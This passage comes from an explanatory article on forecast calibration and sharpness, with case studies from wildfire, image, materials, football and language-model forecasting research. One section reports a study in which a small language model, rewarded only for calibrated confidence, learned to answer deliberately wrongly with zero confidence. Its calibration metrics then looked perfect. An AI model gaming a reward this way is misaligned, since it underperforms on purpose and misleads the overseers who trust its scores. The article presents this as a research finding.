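Neither loss is proper, but under both the forecast still rises with the true probability, so anyone who knows the rule could recover 0.9 from a forecast of 0.69. In theory, the two methods therefore reduce sharpness without losing information. They can also help in practice, because ordinarily trained networks are often overconfident, and making their forecasts less extreme may roughly correct that.

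### Wildfires: corrected overconfidence

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and uncertainty-aware networks on the same task. Each network received 45 days of weather, vegetation and other data for a square kilometre of the Mediterranean region and estimated the probability of a fire there the next day. The networks were trained on data from 2006 to 2019 and tested on data from 2021 and 2022. The strongest Bayesian network used Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution for every weight.

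| Network | ECE | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.031 | 0.762 | 0.840 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.023 | 0.773 | 0.840 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.777 | 0.852 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.012 | 0.779 | 0.852 |
| Bayes by Backprop, also modelling label noise | 0.010 | 0.785 | 0.854 |

F1 combines the share of fires that a network detected with the share of its alarms that were real. AUPRC measures how well the network's probabilities rank fires above non-fires. Higher values are better for both.

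The ordinary network was overconfident at every level of confidence, and a large share of its forecasts were near certainty. The Bayesian network, which Kondylatos and colleagues call more conservative, spread its forecasts more evenly. It also ranked the cases slightly better, so the sharpness it lost was overconfidence rather than information. Monte Carlo dropout shows this more clearly, because its calibration improved while its AUPRC matched the ordinary network's.

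The comparison did not include a recalibrated version of the ordinary network, which might have matched the Bayesian network's ECE with much less computation. The calibration also holds only for the study's artificial mix of two non-fires for every fire. The full data have about five fires for every ten million non-fires, so the probabilities would be far too high if read as the chance of a fire on an ordinary day.

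The study also measures the network's uncertainty about each case as the variance of its sampled probabilities. By that definition, a case to which every sample gives 0.5 has a total uncertainty of zero, although its p(1 − p) is 0.25. The measure covers only the second term of the averaging identity, but it still helps to find doubtful forecasts. When Kondylatos and colleagues discarded the 20% of cases on which the best network was most uncertain, its F1 rose by 7.5%.

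### Image classifiers: too much caution, and some lost information

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, studied small-photograph classifiers built on two large pretrained image networks, BiT and CoAtNet, using datasets with 10, 20 and 100 classes. The baseline averaged forecasts from many dropout runs. They compared it with the same forecasts after isotonic regression (the rising-curve method that CORP uses) and with networks trained with focal loss. They repeated everything 30 times.

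They call a prediction "certain" if its entropy is below a threshold, on a scale where 1 means all classes are equally likely. The table gives the results for 100 classes with BiT and a threshold of 0.2. The Brier scores are in the original form, summed over all classes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Share both correct and certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout average | 68.1% | 0.160 | 0.461 | 19.5% |
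| Dropout average, recalibrated | 68.2% | 0.039 | 0.425 | 28.8% |
| Focal loss | 53.4% | 0.066 | 0.608 | 9.3% |

The averaged dropout predictions were underconfident. Recalibration made them more confident and improved their Brier score while accuracy hardly changed, so the lost sharpness was recoverable. CoAtNet was even more underconfident on the 20-class data. It classified 80.2% of images correctly but was both correct and certain on only 6.6%, which recalibration raised to 38.3%.

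Focal loss is different because the focal-loss network lost information, which the theory above doesn't predict. Gharoun and colleagues conclude that focal loss tends to leave models "excessively uncertain", and this network has the fewest certain predictions in the table. But it also lost nearly 15 percentage points of accuracy, which relabelling its probabilities would not restore. Gharoun and colleagues searched for the best network design separately for focal loss, so the loss function may not be the only cause.

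Whether focal loss makes a model too cautious seems to depend heavily on the network and the task. With BiT on the 10-class data, the focal-loss network was correct and certain on 74.0% of images, compared with 40.1% for the dropout average, and its ECE was only 0.006.

### Magnets: the best-calibrated model knew the least

*Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* compares three models that predict a material's Curie temperature, above which it loses its magnetic order. The least accurate model gave the most trustworthy error bars. Sharpness here is the typical spread of the forecast distributions, in kelvin. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

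| Model | Typical error (RMSE) | Typical predicted spread | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 123 K | 159 K | 0.10 |
| Bagged random forest | 125 K | 45 K | 0.25 |
| Bayesian neural network | 156 K | 123 K | 0.04 |

The calibration error is the average difference between the share of outcomes that the model's intervals should contain and the share they do contain. A Gaussian process predicts a material's temperature from the temperatures of similar materials, and a bagged forest averages many decision trees.

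Comparing the first two columns of numbers gives a rough version of the score gap. The Gaussian process lost sharpness only because it was underconfident, with expected errors of 159 K and actual errors of 123 K. Dividing its spreads by 1.3 would correct this on average without changing its predictions. Its spread would then be about the same as the Bayesian network's, and its typical errors would be 33 K smaller.

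The forest looked three times as sharp as the other models because it was badly overconfident. Its spread of 45 K includes only the disagreement between its members, not the noise in the measurements. The Bayesian network separates the two, giving 117 K for noise and 36 K for disagreement. By the averaging identity for a quantity, their squares add up to the square of the total spread, about 123 K. Used alone, the network's disagreement term had a calibration error of 0.26, almost the same as the forest's.

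The Bayesian network had the best calibration, but its larger errors mean it captured less of the information in the inputs. Its spread was also smaller than its typical error, so there must have been a few very large errors, probably among the hottest materials, that the coverage check didn't detect. The forest's spreads were far too narrow, but they were the best of the three at indicating which predictions would have the largest errors. Multiplying them by about 2.8 might well have produced the most useful forecasts in the study.

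### Recalibration turns E into B, never into C

Recalibrating E replaces her 0.2 with 0.1 and her 0.45 with 0.6, the shares of wet days in her two groups. This produces B's forecasts and lowers U from 0.195 to 0.150 and the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.150. Recalibration can't achieve C's score of 0.064, because it can't separate days that E groups together.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any proper score, the best score a model can reach by replacing its forecasts according to some rule is its original score minus its calibration loss. This remainder is the refinement error, which for the Brier score is the within-group variance. A strictly increasing rule leaves the refinement error unchanged, because the original forecasts can be recovered from the new ones.

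The true frequencies are unknown, so an analyst has to estimate the recalibration rule from cases outside the model's training data. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, treat this as a separate prediction problem. A second model takes only the first model's forecast as input and is trained with a proper score to predict the outcome. With enough data, it learns the observed frequencies without making the overall score worse.

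Simpler rules need less data. Temperature scaling, the most popular one for neural networks, multiplies the log odds of every forecast by one number. That wouldn't correct E's forecasts, because her 0.45 would stay below 0.5 whatever the multiplier. Her log odds also need a constant added. Multiplying them by 2.2 and then adding 0.85 turns 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.45 into 0.6.

A correction can add information only if it uses more than the forecast. Gharoun and colleagues propose one that also uses similar images. If the 20 most similar images in a reserved set support the prediction, the method recalibrates it in the ordinary way. Otherwise it pushes the probabilities towards equality so that a person will check the case. On the 20-class data with BiT, at a threshold of 0.4, this cut the share of predictions that were certain but wrong from 6.7% to 2.4%. However, it also cut the share that were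 certain and correct from 63.0% to 50.5%, and raised the ECE from 0.020 to 0.065. The Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.298 and 0.300, probably because the benefit of the extra information roughly offset the harm from the added caution.

### Boldness-recalibration

A short record is consistent with a range of corrections, some of which give bolder forecasts than others. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, choose the boldest of these, measuring boldness by the standard deviation of the forecasts. Their correction multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, as in E's case.

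To decide how much the data tolerate, they compare two hypotheses. One is that the forecasts are calibrated as they stand, and the other is that they need some correction of this kind. Starting from even odds, they compute the probability of the first hypothesis given the outcomes. Their approximation amounts to

probability of calibration = 1 / (1 + e^Δ/n),

where n is the number of forecasts and Δ is how much the best-fitting correction would improve the total logarithmic score. The user picks a required probability, such as 95%, and the method finds the correction that spreads the forecasts furthest while meeting it.

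They tried this on the probabilities of a home win that the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight gave for all 868 games of the National Hockey League's 2020–21 season. Home teams won 53% of the games.

| Forecasts | Range | Standard deviation | ECE | Brier score | Probability of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26–0.78 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.236 | 0.990 |
| Best-fitting correction | 0.18–0.84 | 0.124 | 0.038 | 0.235 | 0.999 |
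| Boldest at 95% | 0.10–0.91 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.233 | 0.950 |

The best-fitting correction already widens the forecasts, which suggests that the originals were somewhat timid. For comparison, Guthrie and Franck simulated a forecaster who drew numbers at random between 0.26 and 0.77. The best-fitting correction narrowed those forecasts to between 0.51 and 0.56. Even at the 95% setting they ranged only from 0.43 to 0.64, less than half their original range, so the method doesn't make uninformed forecasts bolder.

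The second step, from the best-fitting correction to the boldest one, recovers nothing more. The ranking of the games is the same in all three rows, with an AUROC of 0.65. The extra spread is exaggeration, although 868 games are too few to firmly rule out the boldest correction. The Brier score improves only slightly, from 0.235 to 0.233, and that improvement is measured on the same games used to set the correction.

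A 95% probability of calibration is also a weaker assurance than it sounds. With 868 games, it corresponds to an e^Δ of about 46. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test of the same two hypotheses would give a p-value of 1/46, or about 0.02, and reject calibration at the usual 5% level. The original forecasts would pass, with a p-value of about 0.12. The best-fitting correction is the better choice for someone who wants the most accurate probabilities. The bolder set is useful for seeing how extreme the forecasts could plausibly be, for instance to find promising bets to examine more closely.

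In simulations with 30 to 5,000 forecasts, Guthrie and Franck found that the second step added less spread as the number of forecasts grew. In the larger samples, it always increased the calibration loss and left the resolution almost unchanged.

### Extremising

An average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, so a natural remedy is to move it closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremising. How far to move it depends on how much of the evidence the forecasters share.

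Suppose it rains on half of all days. Two forecasters each have an instrument that is right on 80% of days, and the instruments' errors are independent. Both forecasters are calibrated and give the probability of rain as either 0.8 or 0.2.

| Forecasts | Share of days | Average | Share with rain | Average with log odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
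| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When two independent instruments both point to rain, the evidence for rain is stronger than either forecaster's alone, but averaging their forecasts ignores this. The average has a Brier score of 0.131, already better than each forecaster's 0.160, and an unsharpness U of 0.189. In this case, extremising the average by doubling its log odds makes it exactly calibrated and lowers both numbers to 0.118. This restores the lost sharpness and makes the combined forecast sharper than either forecaster's.

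If the two forecasters were reading the same instrument, they would always agree and their average would already be calibrated. Doubling the log odds would then worsen the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.180. The right multiplier is 1 for fully shared evidence and 2 for two independent sources, and it has to be estimated from past outcomes. Guthrie and Franck point to several studies from 2014 to 2017 that apply this kind of log-odds adjustment to averages of people's forecasts.

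Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy passes the average through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. With both parameters set to 3, the curve turns 0.8 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it would have nearly the same effect here.

For quantities such as temperature, *Combining Predictive Distributions* discusses narrowing each forecaster's distribution before averaging them. Machete suggests something similar for inflation forecasts. He mixes them with the long-run distribution of inflation, which can't by itself make them sharper, so he also adjusts the spread of the original forecasts.

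Another option is to average the forecasters' quantiles instead of their probabilities. If two forecasters issue bell curves centred on 0 and 4 degrees, each with a variance of 1, averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a variance of 5. Averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 2 with a variance of 1. Krüger proves that when the forecasts are calibrated, the quantile average has an expected CRPS no higher than that of the probability average, but is still underconfident. Averaging quantiles therefore loses less sharpness, but the result still needs a correction.

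### Training for refinement first

All of these remedies work on a finished model's probabilities. Berta and colleagues argue that separating calibration loss from refinement error should also change how people train models.

Engineers usually train a network for many passes over its data, called epochs, and keep the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on validation cases held back from training. That loss is the sum of calibration loss and refinement error, which reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the version kept is a compromise that minimizes neither. Late in training, a network can often tell its training cases apart almost perfectly, which drives it to extreme probabilities. Those probabilities are overconfident on new cases, so the calibration loss rises while the refinement error may still be falling.

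Their alternative is to ignore calibration when choosing the epoch. After each epoch, they fit a temperature scaling to the validation cases and record the remaining loss, which estimates the refinement error. They keep the epoch with the lowest remaining loss and apply the temperature scaling to it at the end. The chosen version may be more overconfident than the usual one, but its forecasts distinguish better between cases, and temperature scaling can remove most of the overconfidence by adjusting a single number.

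A simple model shows why one part can change without the other. Berta and colleagues consider a classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, for two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of the same shape. They define its expertise level, which measures how closely the weights point in the best direction, and its confidence level, which measures how large the weights are. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal. If its expertise level is 2 and its confidence level is 1, its log odds are half what they should be. Doubling them corrects this and leaves the error rate at 16%. Nothing in training forces the two levels to match, and a prior or penalty that keeps the weights small directly lowers confidence.

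They tested the method with two image networks, training each ten times on each of three datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the logarithmic score on test images after ordinary epoch selection, and selecting the epoch by estimated refinement error lowered it further. They also tested the method with three kinds of model on 196 tabular datasets. It helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results were noisier on smaller or easier datasets.

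This approach also weakens the case for training with a loss that pulls probabilities inward. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and others, which found that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. Such a loss therefore doesn't help a model that will be recalibrated anyway, and the focal-loss networks with 100 classes show that it can come with lower accuracy, which no later adjustment repairs.

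## What do these measures reveal when forecasters and models are compared?

Each measure used so far can mislead on its own. Taking them in a fixed order helps, because each step rules out something that would make the later numbers misleading.

| Step | What to do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give all forecasters the same cases and the same information cut-off | One of them had easier cases or later news |
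| 2 | Compare a proper score, with the sampling error of the difference, and include a base-rate forecaster | Luck, and scores that look good only because the event is rare |
| 3 | Split the score into calibration loss and resolution | Mistaking wrong labels, which recalibration can fix, for missing information |
| 4 | Compute U and the score gap | Mistaking a timid forecaster for an exaggerating one |
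| 5 | Plot a histogram of the forecasts | Mistaking a few repeated values for a full range |

In step 2, the analyst needs the sampling error of the difference between the two scores. Two forecasters who cover the same days both do badly on the surprising ones, so much of the luck cancels when the analyst subtracts their scores day by day. A common method is the paired bootstrap, in which the analyst redraws the cases at random thousands of times, recomputes the average difference each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

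*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* compares two classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether a passage answers a question. Both learned from the same questions, but for one of them the researchers blanked out the passages that didn't contain an answer. They then recalibrated both classifiers on the same examples and tested them on 1,312 questions, half of them answerable. For one language model, the classifier trained with those passages had a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.106 for the one trained without them and 0.25 for always forecasting the base rate. Discrimination (CORP's name for resolution) accounts for 0.015 of the 0.018 gap between the two classifiers, so further recalibration would close little of it.

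### A football model against the betting market

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) compares a statistical model with the betting market on 2,660 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league. The model rates each club's attack and defence from past goals, giving recent matches more weight, and turns the ratings into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. The market's probabilities come from the final odds before kick-off, with the bookmaker's margin removed.

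| Forecaster | Brier score (three outcomes) | Ranked probability score | ECE, home wins | ECE, away wins | Calibration slope, home wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.572 | 0.1905 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 1.103 |
| Model | 0.586 | 0.1972 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.995 |
| Base rate | 0.657 | 0.2318 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.191 |

The ranked probability score is a version of the Brier score for ordered outcomes. It penalises a confident home-win forecast more if the away team wins than if the match is a draw. The 95% intervals for the market's score (0.1856 to 0.1957) and the model's (0.1921 to 0.2024) overlap. But the paired interval for the difference runs from 0.0046 to 0.0088, so the market's lead is very unlikely to be luck. The market also scored better in each of the seven seasons.

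The base-rate forecaster has the lowest ECE for both home and away wins, although she knows nothing about the teams. An analyst who skipped step 2 and ranked the forecasters by ECE would put her first.

The calibration slope is the multiplier in the best-fitting correction of the forecasts' log odds. A slope of 1 means the forecasts are spread out by the right amount, and a slope above 1 means they should be spread further. The market's slope of 1.103 suggests mild underconfidence. With 2,660 matches the standard error is probably about 0.05, so the slope is only about two standard errors above 1. The correction is small, lowering a market forecast of 0.2 to 0.17 and raising one of 0.8 to 0.81.

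These calibration differences are too small to explain the market's lead. If a forecaster's gaps are all about 0.03, they add only about 0.001 to the Brier score for each outcome, but the market leads by 0.0145 over the three outcomes. Its lead must come almost entirely from resolution. Pitcan describes the market as sharper, without reporting a figure such as U, and concludes that its advantage lies in discrimination.

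Resolution shows which forecaster knows more, but the weaker one might still know something the other doesn't. To find out, Pitcan combined the two forecasts. Each outcome's combined probability is proportional to

(market probability)^(1 − w) × (model probability)^w,

and the weight w is chosen to give the best logarithmic score on earlier seasons. The best weight on the model was zero. A variant built on shots on target earned a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, so it had information that the goals model lacked. Combined with the market, it too earned a weight of zero.

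If the weight can be negative, the best value on the earlier seasons is −0.225. A negative weight divides the market's forecast by a flatter one, which makes it sharper and so corrects for underconfidence. In the test seasons, this weight improved the logarithmic score by only 0.0006, and the interval for the improvement included zero.

The study also shows how much the information cut-off matters. As a check, its auditors introduced a one-line error that gave the model data from slightly after the cut-off. This improved the model's score by 0.0123, nearly twice the gap by which it had trailed the market, and put it ahead. Even with the correct cut-off, the comparison slightly favours the market, because final odds reflect team news that the model doesn't receive.

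### A panel of language models as risk experts

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts give estimates, see an anonymous summary of the panel's views, and can then revise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with language models. They checked calibration against the known success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Five copies of a model, each given different instructions, estimated one agent's success rate from descriptions of the agents and the other agents' results. The panel's answer was the average of their estimates.

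On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, panels of Meta's Llama-4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the same ECE, 0.030. But Maverick's estimates were off by 10.8 percentage points on average and Opus's by 4.9. Maverick's Brier score was 0.170 and Opus's was 0.147.

For a panel of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the overall Brier score over all 36,661 attempted tasks was 0.129:

0.006 (calibration loss) − 0.040 (resolution) + 0.163 (base-rate variance) = 0.129.

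A forecaster who always gave the overall success rate, about one in five, would have scored 0.163. Perfect recalibration would lower the panel's score only to 0.123, so most of its error does not come from poor calibration. Much of the remaining error was probably unavoidable, because the panel gives each agent a single probability for a whole benchmark, so an easy task and a nearly impossible one get the same forecast.

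About 95% of the attempts come from one benchmark, CyberGym, where 23 agents tried 1,507 tasks each. The split therefore depends mostly on 23 forecasts, far fewer than the number of attempts.

Lorenz and Fritz also estimated how large an ECE chance alone would produce. They simulated results 10,000 times as if every estimate were exactly right, recomputing the ECE each time. On the two benchmarks with 40 tasks, the simulated ECEs reached 0.037 to 0.048, and all five models' actual ECEs fell within the simulated range. On CyberGym, the simulated ECEs reached only 0.006, while the five models' actual ECEs were 0.021 to 0.045. Lorenz and Fritz call this a small but detectable miscalibration.

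But that test is stricter than calibration. It assumes that each agent's true success rate equals the estimate, while calibration only requires the estimates to be right on average among agents with the same forecast. Even a calibrated panel would probably fail the test if its estimate for each of the 23 agents were off by five points, in no consistent direction.

### Stated confidence that bunches on a few values

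Language models can state a probability that their own answer is right. The outcome y is then 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Step 1 is hard to satisfy here, because two models answering the same questions get different ones right, so their base rates differ. A useful reference for each model is the Brier score it would get by stating its overall accuracy as the probability for every answer.

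Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning to state their confidence more accurately. During training, the model produces several answers, each gets a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. A typical reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome.

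Before training with the reward methods, the three models stated confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of answers, and their confidence was concentrated on a few high values even when they were wrong. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with three of the methods lowered its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142. But its confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as the AUROC fell from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

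The results on separate test questions were better. On eight mathematical benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.719 for the untrained model and 0.782 to 0.824 after four of the five training methods. The fifth lowered it to 0.684. Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from the training data, which for some methods left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, the easiest ones to tell apart.

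The histogram shows that confidence still clustered on a few values after training with the typical reward. The three most common values covered 68% of answers on the mathematical benchmarks, and 92% with another method. Confidence also responded too little to difficulty. Accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

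Wang and colleagues attribute this to how reinforcement learning explores. Suppose a model nearly always states 0.95, including on a question it gets right 40% of the time. Stating 0.4 would earn the best average reward, but the model almost never tries it, so training rarely reinforces it. They prove that how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states that value.

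They also show how much using only a few probability values can worsen a model's score. If the true chance is p, the expected Brier score is at least p(1 − p) plus the squared distance from p to the nearest value the model uses. On the 40% question, a model that uses only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has an expected score of at least 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a model that gives 0.4.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of training before reinforcement learning, with a wide range of target values. It samples 50 answers to each question and sets the target for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result. If 20 of the 50 are right, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the targets still average 0.4. The training examples include every target value equally often. CalibSFT lowered the average ECE and Brier score and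 raised the average AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods.

The averages hide a trade-off. The table shows results for DCPO, one of the five, on two benchmarks. The last column gives the score the model would get if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy.

| Benchmark and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinervaMath, DCPO | 50.6% | 0.291 | 0.636 | 0.317 | 0.250 |
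| MinervaMath, CalibSFT then DCPO | 50.6% | 0.088 | 0.760 | 0.205 | 0.250 |
| DROP, DCPO | 83.5% | 0.023 | 0.593 | 0.133 | 0.138 |
| DROP, CalibSFT then DCPO | 80.4% | 0.136 | 0.759 | 0.165 | 0.157 |

On MinervaMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, the extra training improved every measure except accuracy, which didn't change. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the original model's Brier score is barely better than that of a constant forecast, even though its ECE is only 0.023. Wang and colleagues call such ECE values deceptively low, because the model's confidence clusters around its accuracy.

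The extra training made the confidence much better at ranking the DROP answers, but raised the Brier score above that of a constant forecast. The original model is better for someone who takes the stated numbers at face value, though anyone who can recalibrate on past answers would probably prefer the retrained one, because its confidence is more informative.

### When the model can choose what happens

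Unlike a rain forecaster, who can't affect the weather, a language model can affect the outcome it forecasts by deliberately giving a wrong answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proper score can therefore create a bad incentive.

Suppose a model's only reward is minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If it has a chance p of being right and states that chance honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p). The expected penalty is the model's unsharpness, which is zero when p is either 1 or 0. Reaching a p of 1 may be difficult, but a model can easily reach a p of 0 by giving answers that are certain to be wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with this reward or with the logarithmic score, it got fewer than one question in a thousand right on each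 of their four datasets.

Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer solves the problem only if the confidence penalty isn't too large. With a penalty of k times the squared error, an honest model expects

p − k × p(1 − p).

With k = 1, the expected score is p², so a better chance of being right always raises it. With k = 2, it is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. On a question with p = 0.3, an honest attempt averages −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

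The trained models behaved accordingly. The researchers made some questions harder by removing source texts at random. On the hardest of these, accuracy was 21% after training for correctness alone, 20% with k = 1 and 10% with k = 2. On the easiest, it was 63%, 63% and 53%. On a dataset of difficult mathematics, the model trained with k = 2 answered almost no questions correctly.

A model that answers "Unknown" to every question with zero confidence has an ECE, a U, a score gap and a Brier score of zero, so it looks perfect on every measure in the table of steps. When a model forecasts whether its own answers are correct, an analyst therefore also has to report accuracy.

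Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that push confidence up or down. All of them are proper, so stating the true chance still maximises the expected reward, but they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One of them gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance is 0.7, saying 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, and saying 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. With the squared-error reward, both lower it by 0.04.

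In tests on three small models, average confidence relative to accuracy mostly shifted in the intended direction. The sign of a model's score gap may therefore depend partly on its reward function. The cautious reward can also lower accuracy, which fell from 53% to 33% on the easier questions in the difficult mathematics dataset.

### A model that forecast its own discoveries

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found nearly the opposite failure, overconfidence. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success, then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model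 had given these an average 61.7% chance of success, but it settled only nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351. Always saying 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and knowing the success rate in advance would have scored 0.093. Calculated from the table, Murphy's split is about

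0.267 (calibration loss) − 0.010 (resolution) + 0.093 (base-rate variance) = 0.350.

Calibration loss is about three quarters of the score, where in the Delphi panel it was about a twentieth.

The forecasts are strongly overconfident, with a score gap of about +0.126. Unsharpness (U) alone would not have shown this, because it is about 0.225, near the maximum of 0.25, which makes the forecasts look hesitant. If the forecasts were right and the problems independent, the model should have solved about 54 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.4, but it solved nine.

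The selection of problems probably made the overconfidence worse. The model chose conjectures it rated at 50% or more, and selecting high estimates tends to favor ones that are too high. The study therefore can't show how well calibrated the model would be on conjectures someone else chose.

Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are still useful for ranking. The AUROC is 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, against five of the other 70. With only nine successes, a standard approximation gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.10. Chance differences between five small groups would produce nearly half of the resolution of 0.010. Two of the solved problems were closely linked, as were another three, so the nine successes are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. The ranking is probably somewhat informative, but there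 are too few successes to say how much.

### Models against markets and human experts

Prediction markets are a natural reference for language models' forecasts of public events, because market prices combine the views of many people. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects models' forecasts on live market questions before anyone knows the outcomes. It treats the market price as a competing forecaster and reports the Brier score, calibration and betting returns separately. Yang and colleagues noted that earlier benchmarks mostly used one measure. ForecastBench draws questions from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets, and it used the Brier score, which on its own doesn't separate calibration from resolution.

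Prophet Arena's first evaluation covered 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, so its standings are no longer current. Many models had small calibration errors but absorbed new information more slowly than the markets as the outcomes drew near. This suggests that the models were weaker in resolution than in calibration.

Comparisons with the market are harder to interpret in Prophet Arena because every model is given the latest market prices before it forecasts, so a model could match the market by copying it. Pitcan made the same mistake in an earlier football study, giving classifiers the bookmaker's odds and then comparing their accuracy with the bookmaker's. Fitting a combination weight, as in the Serie A study, would show whether a model adds any information to the market price.

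*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models' forecasts for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forecasting with web access two hours before kick-off, had a Brier score of 0.497 over the three outcomes, against 0.498 for the bookmakers. Models with web access cited markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models without it. Because Gemini may have looked up the odds, matching them is weaker evidence of its forecasting skill.

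In the main comparison, a day before kick-off, the seven models had Brier scores between 0.506 and 0.546. With 21 pairs of models, a test at the 5% level would flag about one pair by chance even if all the models were equally good. After correction for this, no pair differed significantly. The models also gave nearly the same forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047, which is the variance between them. Web access made a clearer difference, improving the average score from 0.535 to 0.512.

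Schröder and colleagues checked calibration separately and found no consistent bias. They also asked each model for an overall confidence in its forecast. The average Brier score improved from 0.620 in the least confident group of forecasts to 0.423 in the most confident. This doesn't show that the stated confidence adds anything to the probabilities, because some matches are easier to forecast. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.66 on a match she puts at 40%, 30% and 30%, and about 0.34 on one she puts at 80%, 13% and 7%. To find out, an analyst would have to compare each group's score with the score its own probabilities imply.

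When there are no outcomes and the true probabilities are unknown, comparisons with human experts can measure agreement but not calibration or resolution. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated attackers' chances of developing malware with an AI model's help. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by 5.0.

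Even when outcomes are available, there may be too few to tell two forecasters apart. The gap between the Serie A model and the market was 0.0067 in ranked probability score, with a margin of error of about 0.002 over 2,660 matches. Over the 104 matches of a World Cup, the margin would be about five times as wide, at 0.011, so the same gap would be indistinguishable from luck.
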